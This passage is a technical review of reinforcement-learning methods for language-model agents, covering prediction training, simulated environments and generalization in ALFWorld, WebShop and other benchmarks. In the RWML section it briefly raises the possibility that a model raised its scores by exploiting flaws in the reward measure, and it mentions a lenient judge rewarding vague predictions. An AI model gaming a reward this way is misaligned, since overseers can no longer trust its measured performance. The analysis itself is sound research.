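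The expert's demonstrations explain most of the improvement over GRPO alone. The difference between the last two columns is the effect of prediction, which adds 4 to 6 points in ALFWorld and 7 to 11 in WebShop. The researchers gave both versions the same number of supervised updates, so longer training does not explain this gain.

The researchers also used the recorded outcomes to train models on explanations instead of predictions. The model reads what several actions led to and explains why the expert's action was better, and the researchers then train it on the explanation together with the action. After GRPO, these models succeeded in 98% to 99% of ALFWorld tasks and 90% of WebShop tasks, about as good as the models trained on prediction. But when the model wrote its explanations without seeing any outcomes, training on them lowered the ALFWorld success of Llama-3.1-8B from 80.5% to 74.2%,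 before any GRPO. The benefit seems to come from the information in the outcomes, whether the model learns it through prediction or explanation.

### Rewarding predictions for their meaning

A next-token loss also penalizes differences in wording that have nothing to do with the environment's rules. When an agent walks to a countertop in ALFWorld, the game lists each object with a number, such as "butterknife 2", in its own order. A model that predicts cutlery there still gets a high loss if it phrases the sentence differently.

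*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* therefore treats prediction itself as a reinforcement learning problem. In this method, RWML, the model reads the history and a proposed action, reasons about it, and writes down the observation it expects. The reward depends on the angle between the embeddings $E(\hat{o})$ and $E(o)$ of the predicted and real texts:

$$r(\hat{o}, o) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } 1 - \cos\big(E(\hat{o}), E(o)\big) < \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

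For ALFWorld, the researchers set the threshold $\tau$ to 0.2. They warn that values above about 0.5 encourage generic descriptions and values below about 0.1 effectively require an exact match. GRPO compares eight predictions for the same situation and action. The transitions come from the untrained model's own episodes, and this stage uses no task reward.

The researchers tested two alternatives in ALFWorld. One used supervised training to reproduce the next observation word for word, and the other used a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, to judge the predictions. The table gives success rates for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

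| Prediction training | Before task reward | After GRPO on task reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0% | 81.0% |
| Supervised, word for word | 2.8% | 80.4% |
| Reward from a judge, yes or no | 14.5% | not reported |
| Reward from a judge, graded | 3.6% | not reported |
| Reward from embeddings (RWML) | 32.6% | 87.9% |

The judge was too lenient. It gave full marks to a prediction that the next observation would describe what was on the countertop or mention anything special about it. This prediction names no objects and would be true of any visit to a countertop.

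The failure of the supervised version is harder to interpret. Its training data contained observations but no reasoning to copy, so the model learned to answer directly, while the RWML model practised reasoning. Zhang and colleagues also used a word-for-word loss in ALFWorld, and it helped. However, they then trained the model to imitate an expert, which may have restored its ability to act before reinforcement learning began.

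Two texts can have similar embeddings and still differ in the one fact that matters. This was a problem in τ²-Bench, where the agent handles simulated customer-service requests by calling software tools and talking to a customer. The tools reply with structured records, and a missing field barely changes a record's embedding. For those replies, the researchers instead used ROUGE-L, a standard measure of word overlap. Before training on task reward, average success was 31.9% without prediction training, 34.7% with prediction training using embeddings alone, and 38.8% with both measures. Prediction training followed by GRPO on task reward raised it to 43.7%, compared with 38.0% for GRPO alone. The cooking game could pose a similar problem, since a sentence saying the lettuce is on the board shares nearly all its words with one saying it is in the agent's hand.

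RWML gives the clearest evidence in this group that training improved the model's ability to predict what its actions will do. On 512 unseen transitions, the share of acceptable predictions rose from 16.8% to 76.2% in ALFWorld and from 18.9% to 73.8% in τ²-Bench. These figures use the same measure as the reward, so the model could have raised them by exploiting flaws in that measure. Human annotators also judged the predictions, using a stricter standard and without knowing which model had written each one. The share they accepted rose from 11% to 67% in ALFWorld and from 13% to 61% in τ²-Bench.

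The model also chose better actions, although training never rewarded its choices. The proportion of invalid or unproductive actions in ALFWorld fell from 59% to 39%. To rule out practice with the format as the cause, the researchers trained another model on the same data but rewarded it only for well-formed answers. Its success rate was 15.1%, only slightly above the untrained model's 13.0%. But better predictions did not always lead to better choices. On the harder τ²-Bench, Qwen2.5-7B improved little with RWML, while the stronger Qwen3-8B improved a good deal.

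Because RWML learns from reward, rare successes are again a problem. An initial accuracy of 16.8% is high enough to learn from, but the method would presumably fail on arbitrary facts like the renamed functions in SE-BENCH.

The choice of transitions matters too. In ALFWorld, 43% of the untrained model's actions were invalid. A separately trained model could already predict about 30% of the transitions, and the researchers kept only a tenth of those. Without this filtering, success dropped to 2.9%. With episodes from a script that took no invalid actions, skipping the filtering reduced success only from 26.5% to 22.0%. The agent needs some invalid actions to learn what an environment doesn't allow, but too many can apparently ruin the training.

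### Predicting while learning the task

The methods so far finish most or all of their prediction training before the agent starts to pursue reward. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ENVRL*, do both at once. After each batch of episodes, they add two losses to the usual objective:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} - \lambda(t)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(o_{t+1} \mid o_t, a_t)\big] - \lambda(t)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(a_t \mid o_t, o_{t+1})\big]$$

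The first added term is the prediction loss. The second is an inverse-dynamics loss, which trains the model to identify the action that led from one observation to the next. If the lettuce was in the agent's hand and is now on the free board, the model should answer that the agent put it there. The model can't learn much about refused actions from this second task, because many different refused actions leave the kitchen unchanged.

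The weight $\lambda$ shrinks as training goes on. At update $u$ of $U$, it is

$$\lambda = \frac{\lambda_0}{2}\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi u}{U}\right),$$

so it starts at $\lambda_0$, is half as large midway and reaches zero at the end. Wang and colleagues set $\lambda_0$ to 0.2 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 0.1 for one with 7 billion.

| Training | ALFWorld, 1.5B | WebShop, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 7B |
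|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 72.8% | 56.8% | 77.6% | 66.1% |
| GRPO with EnvRL | 77.4% | 67.0% | 80.4% | 68.6% |
| GiGPO | 86.7% | 67.4% | 90.8% | 75.2% |
| GiGPO with EnvRL | 91.8% | 74.2% | 94.5% | 76.3% |

EnvRL did better in all eight comparisons, but the results typically varied by 2 to 5 points between the three runs, so several of the smaller gains could be chance. The additional losses reuse episodes the agent has already played, so they took only 1.6 seconds per update, compared with about 155 seconds for playing the episodes. EnvRL also matched the reward-only agent's final success rate after 61% to 78% of the training steps.

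Whether predicting observations causes the improvement is less clear. With GRPO and the smaller model in ALFWorld, the prediction loss alone gave 73.5% and the inverse-dynamics loss alone gave 71.9%, both close to plain GRPO's 72.8%. Only combining the two losses improved the result much. In WebShop, either loss alone produced most of the gain.

The prediction losses can also reduce task success. Keeping their weight constant lowered success to 74.2% in ALFWorld and 62.8% in WebShop, and doubling the initial weight to 0.4 erased nearly all the benefit in both. Wang and colleagues judge the method by task success, so it is unclear whether the agent still predicts well at the end of training, after the weight on the prediction losses has fallen to zero.

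VAGEN, a 2025 method for agents that receive images, instead gives the agent extra reward during reinforcement learning for correctly describing the current state and predicting the next one. Chen and colleagues built their own version for text games and tested it on four small models, with the same coordinates in the prompt as SPA. It did better than PPO with coordinates in seven of eight comparisons on Sokoban and FrozenLake, though usually by less than SPA did. But in Sudoku, all four models ended with a success rate of 0.1% or lower, including one that reached 45% without the extra reward.

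Chen and colleagues suspect that the reward for predictions competes with the reward for the task, which would be consistent with EnvRL's results at high or constant weights. They also acknowledge that their version of VAGEN may not perform as well as the method can.

### What carries over to another game

Learning to predict one game does not necessarily help a model with another. Chen and colleagues took an agent trained with SPA on Sokoban and tested it on FrozenLake, where it succeeded in 15.9% of attempts, compared with 17.2% for the untrained model. Both solved 49.2% of the FrozenLake puzzles at least once in eight attempts. The games share a grid and four directions of movement, but a move can push a box in Sokoban and slide the player sideways in FrozenLake.

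Transfer within a game was better, at least in FrozenLake. Learning to predict a 4-by-4 grid before reinforcement learning on a 6-by-6 one worked nearly as well as learning to predict the larger grid. In Sokoban, agents solved almost none of the larger boards with two boxes, whether they had trained on small boards with one box (0.9% solved) or directly on the larger boards (0.1%).

Skill at prediction may transfer more easily than skill at acting. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a report by the Qwen team at Alibaba, describes language models trained to imitate whole environments. In one experiment, the team used reinforcement learning to train a model to predict only the output of a computer terminal. A judge model then scored its predictions against real observations on a scale from 0 to 100. The score rose from 32.8 to 47.0 for the terminal, from 52.0 to 63.5 for software engineering, from 20.2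 to 32.0 for web search and from 53.5 to 58.5 for calls to other software tools.

The Qwen team takes this as evidence that the model learned how environments respond in general, such as how an error in one step affects later steps. But the gains in the other areas appeared within the first ten training steps, which is very fast for learning new rules. Part of the improvement may come from learning to write predictions that the judge scores well.

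### Training inside a simulated environment

A model that predicts observations well enough could replace the environment. The agent would act, the model would predict the result, and the agent would learn from the simulated episode. The agent could then practice tasks where real mistakes are irreversible or where nobody can run a copy of the software. The Qwen-AgentWorld team trained simulators of this kind, the largest with 397 billion parameters, on more than 10 million recorded episodes from seven kinds of environment, including terminals, websites, phones and search engines.

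The agent risks learning the simulator's rules instead of the environment's. Reinforcement learning would maximize expected reward under the simulator's distribution $\hat{p}(o' \mid o, a)$, and nothing in the simulated episodes shows where $\hat{p}$ is wrong. Suppose the simulator has learned from ordinary text that a cutting board can hold several vegetables, which is false in the environment. When the agent puts its lettuce next to the tomato, the simulator predicts that both are on the board, the agent completes the salad, and the reward reinforces the mistake. The agent may well have started with the same error, since both models learned from similar text. SPA gives a small example of this harm: fine-tuning on the model's own mistaken states made the agent perform worse than no fine-tuning.

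Errors can also accumulate, because the simulator's earlier outputs are part of its input at the next step. In the ALFWorld test of RWML, 76% of single predictions were correct. At that rate, if errors were independent, only about 7% of ten-step episodes would be free of them. Real errors are not independent, and many are harmless, but the Qwen team observed that mistakes in the first turn carry forward into later ones. It also found that when the simulator doesn't receive a detailed description of the starting state, the simulation drifts from the real environment's behaviour and the agent gains less.

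The team had a judge model score 2,170 predictions against real observations for format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality. The largest Qwen-AgentWorld model had the best average, 58.7 out of 100, just ahead of GPT-5.4 at 58.3. With each of three different judge models, factuality scored lowest of the five criteria, and format and consistency scored highest. Simulators are therefore better at producing plausible observations than true ones, and an agent inside the simulation cannot tell the difference. Web search was the hardest to simulate, with a best score of 37.8.

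An imperfect simulator can still be useful. The Qwen team trained a 35-billion-parameter agent on 4,000 simulated tasks for OpenClaw, a platform for agents that handle things like email, scheduling and files. None of the simulator's training data came from OpenClaw. The table gives the agent's scores on two benchmarks.

| Simulator used for training | Claw-Eval | QwenClawBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.4 | 47.9 |
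| Qwen3.6-Plus, a general model | 66.7 | 47.8 |
| Qwen-AgentWorld, 397 billion parameters | 69.7 | 55.0 |

Practice with the general model hardly helped, so the benefit depended on how well the simulator imitated the environment.

Another argument for simulated training is that real environments can respond inconsistently. A live search engine returns different results from one week to the next, and a page may fail to load for reasons unrelated to the agent's choice. A simulator that follows a fixed description can respond more consistently, which makes it easier to tell which actions helped. The Qwen team reports that an agent trained with simulated search scored 50.3%, while one trained with a live search engine scored 45.6%. But the team had instructed the simulator to make the task harder, for example by returning incomplete results that forced the agent to search again. Simulated training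 without such instructions produced a far smaller gain, which suggests that the choice of practice tasks mattered more than consistency.

For the search tasks, the simulator also generated a fictional world with its own facts. The agent had to search instead of answering from memory, and it was less likely to mistake an invented fact for a real one. But it could still learn false dynamics. If the fictional search engine gave a helpful answer to every vague query, the agent would learn to write vague queries, which a real search engine would not return useful results for.

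## Whether corrections hold for new objects, wordings and tasks

An agent that has learned to take lettuce to the free cutting board has corrected one choice in one kitchen. The correction is more useful if it still holds when the lettuce is replaced with a carrot, the command "put" is changed to "place", or the agent has to make a different dish. The rule about boards is the same in all three cases, so an agent that knows the rule should need no further training. An agent that has only learned which commands to give in response to which words might fail in any of them. Testing these changes therefore also gives indirect evidence of what the agent learned.

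### New names for objects

Carta and colleagues froze the weights of agents trained on the mixed grid-world tasks, then changed one part of the text at a time without changing the rules. The table gives average success rates for two separately trained agents, each tested on 1,000 episodes. The last two rows cover only the task of going to an object, which the trained agent completes about 80% of the time in English.

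| Change | Example | Trained | Untrained | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 89% | 11% | 15% |
| Goals left out of training | yellow box | 87% | 12% | 15% |
| Different nouns | "key" becomes "chair" | 87% | 9% | 15% |
| Different colour words | "red" becomes "vermillion" | 87% | 16% | 15% |
| Invented nouns and colours | "red key" becomes "faze dax" | 88% | 11% | 15% |
| Synonyms for commands | "go forward" becomes "move ahead" | 12% | 2% | 15% |
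| New combination of tasks | pick up one object, then another | 12% | 2% | 5% |
| Only the commands in French | "turn left" becomes "tourner à gauche" | 15% | 26% | 30% |
| Everything in French | | 2% | 3% | 30% |

These figures come from the paper's appendix, and the main text differs in places. The main text reports that invented words reduced success by 13%, but the appendix shows a loss of one percentage point. The main text also gives different success rates for the untrained model, 1% with synonyms and 7% on the new combination. These differences don't change the overall pattern that new object names did little harm while new command names greatly reduced success.

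Carta and colleagues conclude from the object tests that the agent has grounded the words that describe the room's geometry, such as "steps" as a measure of distance. The results fit that explanation, but the tests require fairly little of the agent. If the goal is to go to the faze dax and the observation includes "You see a faze dax 2 steps left", the agent only has to find the same two words in both places and act on the distance that follows, without knowing what a dax is.

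One rule in this game depends on the kind of object, since a key opens a door of its own colour. An agent that had learned this rule through the word "key" might well lose it when keys are renamed "daxes". But the trained agent never learned to unlock doors, so the test could not show this loss. The average is also weighted towards quick tasks, so the test mostly measures going to objects and picking them up.

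By the same reasoning, an agent that has learned the cutting-board limit for lettuce would probably apply it to a carrot too, because the limit holds for every ingredient. The grid-world tests do not show that an agent would correctly apply a rule to new objects when the rule covers only certain objects.

### New words for actions

For the synonym test, Carta and colleagues replaced "pick up" with "take", "drop" with "release", "toggle" with "switch", and "turn" with "rotate". They first asked Flan-T5 whether each pair meant the same thing and kept only the synonyms it accepted. The prompt also listed the new commands, but success still fell by 87%.

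Carta and colleagues attribute the fall to the agent overfitting to the particular words of its training commands. They also point out that the trained agent still did better than the untrained model, and infer that grounding a word partly grounds its synonyms. This inference is hard to accept, because the trained agent succeeded in 12% of episodes and random actions succeed in 15%. The 12% is an average over two agents, with a 99% confidence interval of 12 points either way. By the formula Carta and colleagues used for the interval, the two agents must have scored roughly 7% and 17%.

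The untrained model's score of 2% is also odd, since it scored 11% with the original commands. The new words seem to have drawn it towards useless actions. This may be because of the bias towards short actions, which GLAM does not correct. The short, common word "take" may have scored higher than the commands for moving. If so, part of the trained agent's failure would come from the scoring rule rather than from what it had learned about the room.

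The difference between objects and commands may also come from what varied during training. The objects changed between episodes, for example from a green ball to a purple key, so a policy tied to one name would have earned little reward. The six commands stayed the same. Each update compared and adjusted the probabilities of those six strings, which did not include "move ahead". Training on "go forward" could improve the use of "move ahead" only if the model processed the two phrases similarly enough for a change in one to affect the other. The result suggests that it did not, although the model could identify the phrases as synonyms.

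This is evidence against the view that grounding connects the effect of a turn with the meaning of "turn left", in which case any phrase with the same meaning would work equally well. The experiment measured only the model's choices, so it doesn't show what effect the model predicts for "rotate left".

Flan-T5's training text included several languages, and it can translate simple sentences, so Carta and colleagues tested whether the grounding would carry over to French. With everything in French, the trained agent succeeded in 2% of episodes, far below the 30% achieved by an agent acting at random. An agent can do that badly only by getting stuck, presumably by repeating a command that has no effect. But the untrained model succeeded in only 3% of episodes, so training probably didn't cause the problem.

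Carta and colleagues suggest that grounding fails to carry over when too many words change at once. To check this, they translated only the commands into French and kept the prompt in English, and success rose to 15%. They take this as evidence that trained agents generalize to related words in other languages. However, the untrained model scored 26% with the same mix of languages, so training on English commands had made the agent worse at using French ones, the opposite of what a transfer of grounding would produce. Command length also can't explain everything, because the untrained model scored close to random play even though the French commands for moving have three words each.

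### New prompt formats

A program can describe the same kitchen in different formats, such as a list of labelled fields or a short paragraph. Carta and colleagues relied on training to adapt the model to a single template. *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments* (2024) examined the downside of that adaptation, which it calls prompt overfitting. The study used Flan-T5 with 78 million and 780 million parameters, and GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion. The models were trained in BabyAI-Text and in TWC-Medium, a text game about putting household objects where they belong.

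Reinforcement learning made the models more sensitive to how the prompt was formulated. The researchers tested this by measuring success rates. They also examined the models' embeddings to see whether these reflected the state of the game or the formatting of the prompt. Finally, they used saliency, a measure of how strongly each part of the prompt influences the output, to check whether a model relied on the same information when the format changed.

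*Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments* adds a contrastive term to the training loss. This term pulls together the representations of one situation described in different formats and pushes others apart. The paper reports that this made the agents less sensitive to the format and helped them generalize better, without lowering performance compared with the more obvious remedy of training on several formats at once.

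Both remedies fit the explanation above for the object tests, that an agent learns to ignore whatever varies in training. Varying the command words might therefore also help the agent handle synonyms, though Carta and colleagues did not try it.

Prompt overfitting is also relevant to the earlier worry that a trained agent may answer questions about outcomes wrongly just because the format is unfamiliar. The study gives some reason to take that worry seriously, because it reports that the contrastive method also improved the models' knowledge about the environment.

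### New combinations of familiar tasks

Carta and colleagues' agents had practised picking up an object, and picking up one object and then going to another. The new task was to pick up two objects in a given order. The trained agent succeeded 12% of the time, more than any other agent, but the advantage is small given the intervals of six points for the trained agent and five for random play.

The low score is weak evidence about whether the agent can combine skills, because the agent had not mastered the skills it needed to combine. On two-step training tasks, it succeeded 22% of the time with instructions that used "then" and 17% with those that used "after". Carta and colleagues suggest that "then" is easier because the instruction lists the actions in the order they must be done. The new task also requires the agent to put down the first object before picking up the second. In training,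 it had needed to drop objects only when placing one beside another.

Tan and colleagues obtained much better results in VirtualHome, where their agents had fully mastered the tasks they were trained on. They tested one agent trained to heat a pancake and another trained to settle down to watch television with milk and chips. They ran 100 test episodes for each unseen task.

| Unseen task | Trained on | Untrained | Trained |
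|---|---|---|---|
| Heat cheese | pancake | 66% | 100% |
| Heat a hamburger | pancake | 79% | 100% |
| Heat an apple pie | pancake | 85% | 100% |
| Heat a pizza | pancake | 64% | 100% |
| Wash a plate | pancake | 65% | 100% |
| Do the laundry | pancake | 35% | 100% |
| Watch television | pancake | 4% | 97% |
| Heat a pancake | television | 66% | 77% |

The first four tasks only replace the pancake with another food, so they resemble the grid-world tests with new nouns. Washing a plate and doing the laundry use different appliances, but the agent follows nearly the same procedure of putting something into a machine.

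The result on the television task is the most striking, because the agent has to fetch two things, change rooms, put something down, switch on the television and sit on the sofa. However, the size of the gain is uncertain, because another table in the same paper lists the untrained model's score on this task as 45% instead of 4%, which would reduce the gain from 93 points to 52.

The list of permitted actions is part of the explanation. The task has 17 actions, but the program offers only those that make sense at the moment. For example, the agent can grab the chips only when they are within reach, and at that point it can no longer choose to reach for them. In the successful episode that Tan and colleagues print, the agent never chooses among more than seven actions. When it is in the kitchen holding the milk and chips, it can only walk to the living room, the bathroom or the bedroom.

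The wording of the actions also helps training on the pancake task carry over to the television task. Tan and colleagues use "walk to" for rooms, "reach for" for food and "move to" for furniture. In the pancake task, everything the agent needs is in the kitchen where it starts, so every "walk to" action is a mistake. Untrained LLaMA-7B gives these actions a combined probability of 43% at the first step, which training has to correct. At the first step of the television task, the same model gives leaving the kitchen a probability of 52%, before it has picked up anything. An agent that had only learned to avoid "walk to" whenever another action was available would collect the milk and chips first, then leave when it had no other option.

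This explanation would also account for the weak transfer in the other direction, though Tan and colleagues did not test it. The television task requires one walk to another room, so training on it would do less to teach an agent to stay in the kitchen when it should be heating a pancake. The agent trained on the television task succeeded in 77% of pancake episodes, only 11 percentage points more than the untrained model.

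Success rates also don't show how directly the agents worked. Tan and colleagues report the average return, which is lower when the agent takes longer because each step multiplies the final reward by 0.95. The agent heating the cheese averaged 0.77, which is the return for finishing in the minimum of six actions. The pancake agent averaged 0.43 on the television task, which corresponds to about 17 actions where 11 would do. The television agent averaged only 0.26 when heating a pancake, or roughly 22 actions in a typical success instead of six. The untrained model averaged 0.20 on that task, but both returns varied so much between episodes that the difference means little.

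These agents had clearly learned something useful beyond the training task. In the first six tasks, they learned a procedure that applies to new objects and machines. In the television task, they may have learned little more than a preference for dealing with things nearby, which was enough because the program ruled out most other mistakes. A list of available actions makes an agent more reliable, but the agent then never has to learn which actions are possible. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, found that agents trained with such a list came to depend on it, which hurt their performance in other environments.

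### From easy tasks to hard ones

Xi and colleagues also tested whether practice on easy tasks prepares an agent for hard ones in the same environment. They used WebShop, ALFWorld, BabyAI, TextCraft and SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine). They divided each environment's tasks by how well Qwen2.5-7B did on them in eight attempts before training, then used GRPO to train separate agents on the easy tasks and on the hard ones. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's scores on hard test tasks, out of 100. The last column divides the gain from training on easy tasks by the gain from training on hard ones.

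| Environment | Untrained | Trained on easy tasks | Trained on hard tasks | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 17.4 | 77.5 | 81.4 | 94% |
| BabyAI | 47.9 | 76.1 | 77.9 | 94% |
| ALFWorld | 21.4 | 89.7 | 94.6 | 93% |
| TextCraft | 16.0 | 47.4 | 57.3 | 76% |
| SearchQA | 10.4 | 21.1 | 27.0 | 64% |

In WebShop, training on easy tasks raised the score on hard ones by 60.1 points, nearly as much as training on the hard tasks did. Xi and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning adapts an agent to the environment as a whole, so what the agent learns applies to tasks of other lengths and difficulties.

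A task counted as hard if the untrained model tended to fail it, and the model may have failed many easy and hard tasks for the same reasons, such as wasting turns or using the search box badly. If so, training on easy tasks would correct those errors on hard tasks too. BabyAI provides some evidence of this, since training on easy tasks there cut the smaller model's average episode from 10.8 turns to 4.2 and its output from 625 tokens to 161.

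Training on easy tasks helped less where hard tasks require something that the easy ones don't contain. TextCraft's hard tasks presumably need longer chains of recipes. SearchQA's hard questions require facts that the agent has to find, and it can't get them just from knowing how the search engine responds. Xi and colleagues had GPT-5-mini classify the failures of trained agents, and it attributed 23.8% of those in SearchQA to guessing or fabrication, even though these agents had trained in that environment.

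Training on easy tasks can correct a belief about hard ones only if the belief makes a difference in both. In the cooking game, for example, the kitchen for the plain tomato salad has one tomato and one board, so the agent never has a second vegetable to put down. However much it practises there, it never encounters the one-item limit, which matters only when it also has to prepare lettuce.

Training on easy tasks can also improve performance on hard tasks more than training on the hard tasks themselves. The smaller model, with 3 billion parameters, scored 2.3 on TextCraft's hard tasks before training. Training on easy tasks raised this to 49.4, while training on the hard tasks raised it to 42.2. One would expect this when successes are rare. If the model had a 2.3% chance on every hard task, 83% of groups of eight attempts would contain no success. An agent that has practised on easy tasks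 succeeds more often when it reaches the hard ones.

Xi and colleagues therefore recommend training on easy tasks first, then hard ones, and say that this order worked best in most cases. It had the highest overall score of the five training schedules in five of ten comparisons. It worked particularly well for the larger model in TextCraft, where the score on hard tasks reached 64.0, compared with 57.0 for the reverse order. In WebShop, the same model scored 77.5 on hard tasks, no higher than after training on easy tasks alone.

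### Reinforcement learning and imitation compared

Carta and colleagues tested whether online interaction makes an agent more robust than imitation does by training Flan-T5 to go to an object in three ways. One agent learned by reinforcement learning over 400,000 steps. The other two learned by behavioural cloning from 400,000 recorded steps, one using recordings of a scripted bot that always succeeds and the other using recordings of the reinforcement-learning agent.

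| Training | Normal words | Invented words |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 82% | 74% |
| Cloning the perfect bot | 73% | 63% |
| Cloning the reinforcement-learning agent | 69% | 70% |

Carta and colleagues emphasize that the agent trained with reinforcement learning did best in both conditions and lost less than the clone of the bot when the words changed. But the losses were 8 and 10 points, which are too close to tell apart when the cloned agents' scores have intervals of 7 or 8 points either way.

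The higher level of success is somewhat better evidence. The agent trained with reinforcement learning did better than a clone of a perfect bot. A likely reason is that the bot never turns the wrong way, so its clone has no examples of how to recover, while the agent has been rewarded for recovering from its own mistakes.

The clone in the third row never acted in the environment during training, yet its performance didn't drop when the words changed. This doesn't fit the idea that interaction makes an agent robust to new words. The clone had copied an agent that sometimes made mistakes, so its data included more varied situations than the bot's. That variety may protect against new words whether or not an agent collects its own data, but the result could also be due to chance.

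The comparison has other weaknesses. The cloned agents trained with a learning rate 500 times as high and went through their data once, while the reinforcement-learning agent went through each batch four times. Carta and colleagues took these settings from earlier work and did not tune the ones for reinforcement learning. A better-tuned clone might have matched the reinforcement-learning agent.

They also point to an earlier result from ScienceWorld, where language models trained by cloning did worse than a much smaller network trained from random weights by reinforcement learning. Xi and colleagues cite several later studies in which reinforcement learning transferred better to new tasks than supervised training did, but they note that most of this work used single-turn tasks such as answering a question. In those tasks, a model's mistakes can't lead it into an unfamiliar situation, so the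 tasks don't test what is probably the main advantage of learning from its own episodes.

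## Whether training in one environment helps or harms in others

An agent that moves to a different environment faces new rules as well as new words. What it learned about cutting boards in a kitchen won't help it in an online shop. It may also have learned skills that would help anywhere, such as reading observations carefully or giving up a plan that isn't working, or it may have picked up habits that work only in the kitchen. In 2026, two groups trained language models in one environment and tested them in others without further training. Xi and colleagues found small gains on average, while Liu and colleagues, in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, found losses nearly everywhere.

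### Small and uneven gains

Xi and colleagues used the same five environments and Qwen2.5 models as in their comparison of easy and hard tasks. The table gives the 7-billion-parameter model's scores out of 100, with one row for each environment it trained in.

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
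| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

On average, training raised the score by 41 points in the environment where the model trained and by 3.4 points in the other four. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the average gains were 51 and 3.3 points.

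Most of the larger model's gain in environments it wasn't trained in comes from BabyAI. Agents trained in other environments improved on BabyAI by 10.6 points on average, and without it the average gain falls from 3.4 points to 1.7. Some of the improvement may come from finishing tasks faster. The usual BabyAI reward shrinks with every step, and if the test score does too, an agent can raise its score by taking fewer steps on tasks it could already solve.

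ALFWorld and SearchQA scores hardly improved after training in other environments. Xi and colleagues attribute this to strict checking of actions and uninformative feedback, such as ALFWorld's "Nothing happens". But they list five properties for each environment, including strict checking and all-or-nothing reward, and TextCraft's five are the same as ALFWorld's. Yet the larger model's TextCraft score rose after training in any of the other environments. If their explanation is right, TextCraft and ALFWorld must differ in something not on the list, perhaps how informative their error messages are.

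The results also changed with model size. TextCraft was the best training environment for the larger model, with an average gain of 6.7 points in other environments, and the worst for the smaller one, with an average loss of 0.7. Training in WebShop raised the smaller model's ALFWorld score by 9.9 points and lowered the larger model's by 2.4. Some of this variation must be chance. Xi and colleagues averaged eight attempts at each task, which reduces noise in testing but not differences between training runs. In *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025), the paper that introduced GiGPO, repeated GRPO runs of a 7-billion-parameter model had a standard deviation of about 5 points in ALFWorld, even though the model was trained there. The conference version of the study by Xi and colleagues, *Does Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, describes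 transfer to unseen environments as "unstable", which fits the table better than the earlier version's "weaker".

### Losses nearly everywhere

Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO in WebShop, Sokoban, ALFWorld or ScienceWorld. They ran 150 training steps with three random seeds and averaged success over the last four saved versions of the model. Untrained Llama almost never succeeded in WebShop or ScienceWorld, so training elsewhere could hardly lower its success there. They therefore prepared two starting models, one with 20 steps of reinforcement learning in WebShop and the other with a supervised warm-up, mainly on expert demonstrations from ScienceWorld. The table gives success rates in percent.

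| Training | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief WebShop training only | 25.8 | 34.4 | 12.5 | 3.1 |
| then ALFWorld | 73.0 | 15.2 | 14.0 | not reported |
| then more WebShop | 10.8 | 58.0 | 12.8 | not reported |
| then Sokoban | 20.5 | 15.0 | 48.5 | not reported |
| Supervised warm-up only | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| then ALFWorld | 82.5 | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
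| then WebShop | 17.0 | 67.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| then Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | 49.8 | 13.0 |
| then ScienceWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | 38.2 |

Success in the other environments fell in 16 of 18 comparisons and rose in the remaining two, by 1.5 and 0.3 points. The average loss was 9.5 points with the first starting model and 4.4 with the second.

### Why the two studies disagree

Only WebShop and ALFWorld appear in both studies.

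| Study and starting model | WebShop, before and after ALFWorld training | ALFWorld, before and after WebShop training |
|---|---|---|
| Xi and colleagues, 3B | 15.3 → 21.9 | 13.2 → 23.1 |
| Xi and colleagues, 7B | 28.6 → 34.3 | 26.6 → 24.1 |
| Liu and colleagues, brief WebShop training | 34.4 → 15.2 | 25.8 → 10.8 |
| Liu and colleagues, supervised warm-up | 38.3 → 30.5 | 21.9 → 17.0 |

After ALFWorld training, the WebShop score rose in one study and fell in the other. (Another table in Liu and colleagues' paper gives 10.8 and 17.8 instead of 15.2 and 30.5, which would make the falls larger.) Both studies used these two environments, so the choice of environments can't explain this disagreement. It does affect the averages, since much of Xi and colleagues' average comes from BabyAI, which Liu and colleagues did not use.

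The starting model probably explains a good part of the WebShop result. Llama had learned to shop in 20 training steps just before the experiment, and ALFWorld training then removed about half of that new skill. At 15.2%, the agent was still far better at shopping than the original Llama. Consistent with this explanation, the first starting model had not practised Sokoban, and its success at Sokoban did not fall. Xi and colleagues started from models as released, so they tested whether ALFWorld training adds anything to what a model can already do, while Liu and colleagues tested whether a recently learned skill survives it.

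Scoring may also contribute. *Gated-BEPO* (2026), a paper on credit assignment for agents, explains that the original WebShop benchmark scores each purchase between 0 and 1 for how well it matches the request, while strict success requires a perfect match. In *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, untrained Qwen2.5-7B averaged 26.4 out of 100 on the graded score but found a perfect match only 7.8% of the time. ReAct-style prompting alone, which has the model reason and act, raised these to 46.2 and 19.5%.

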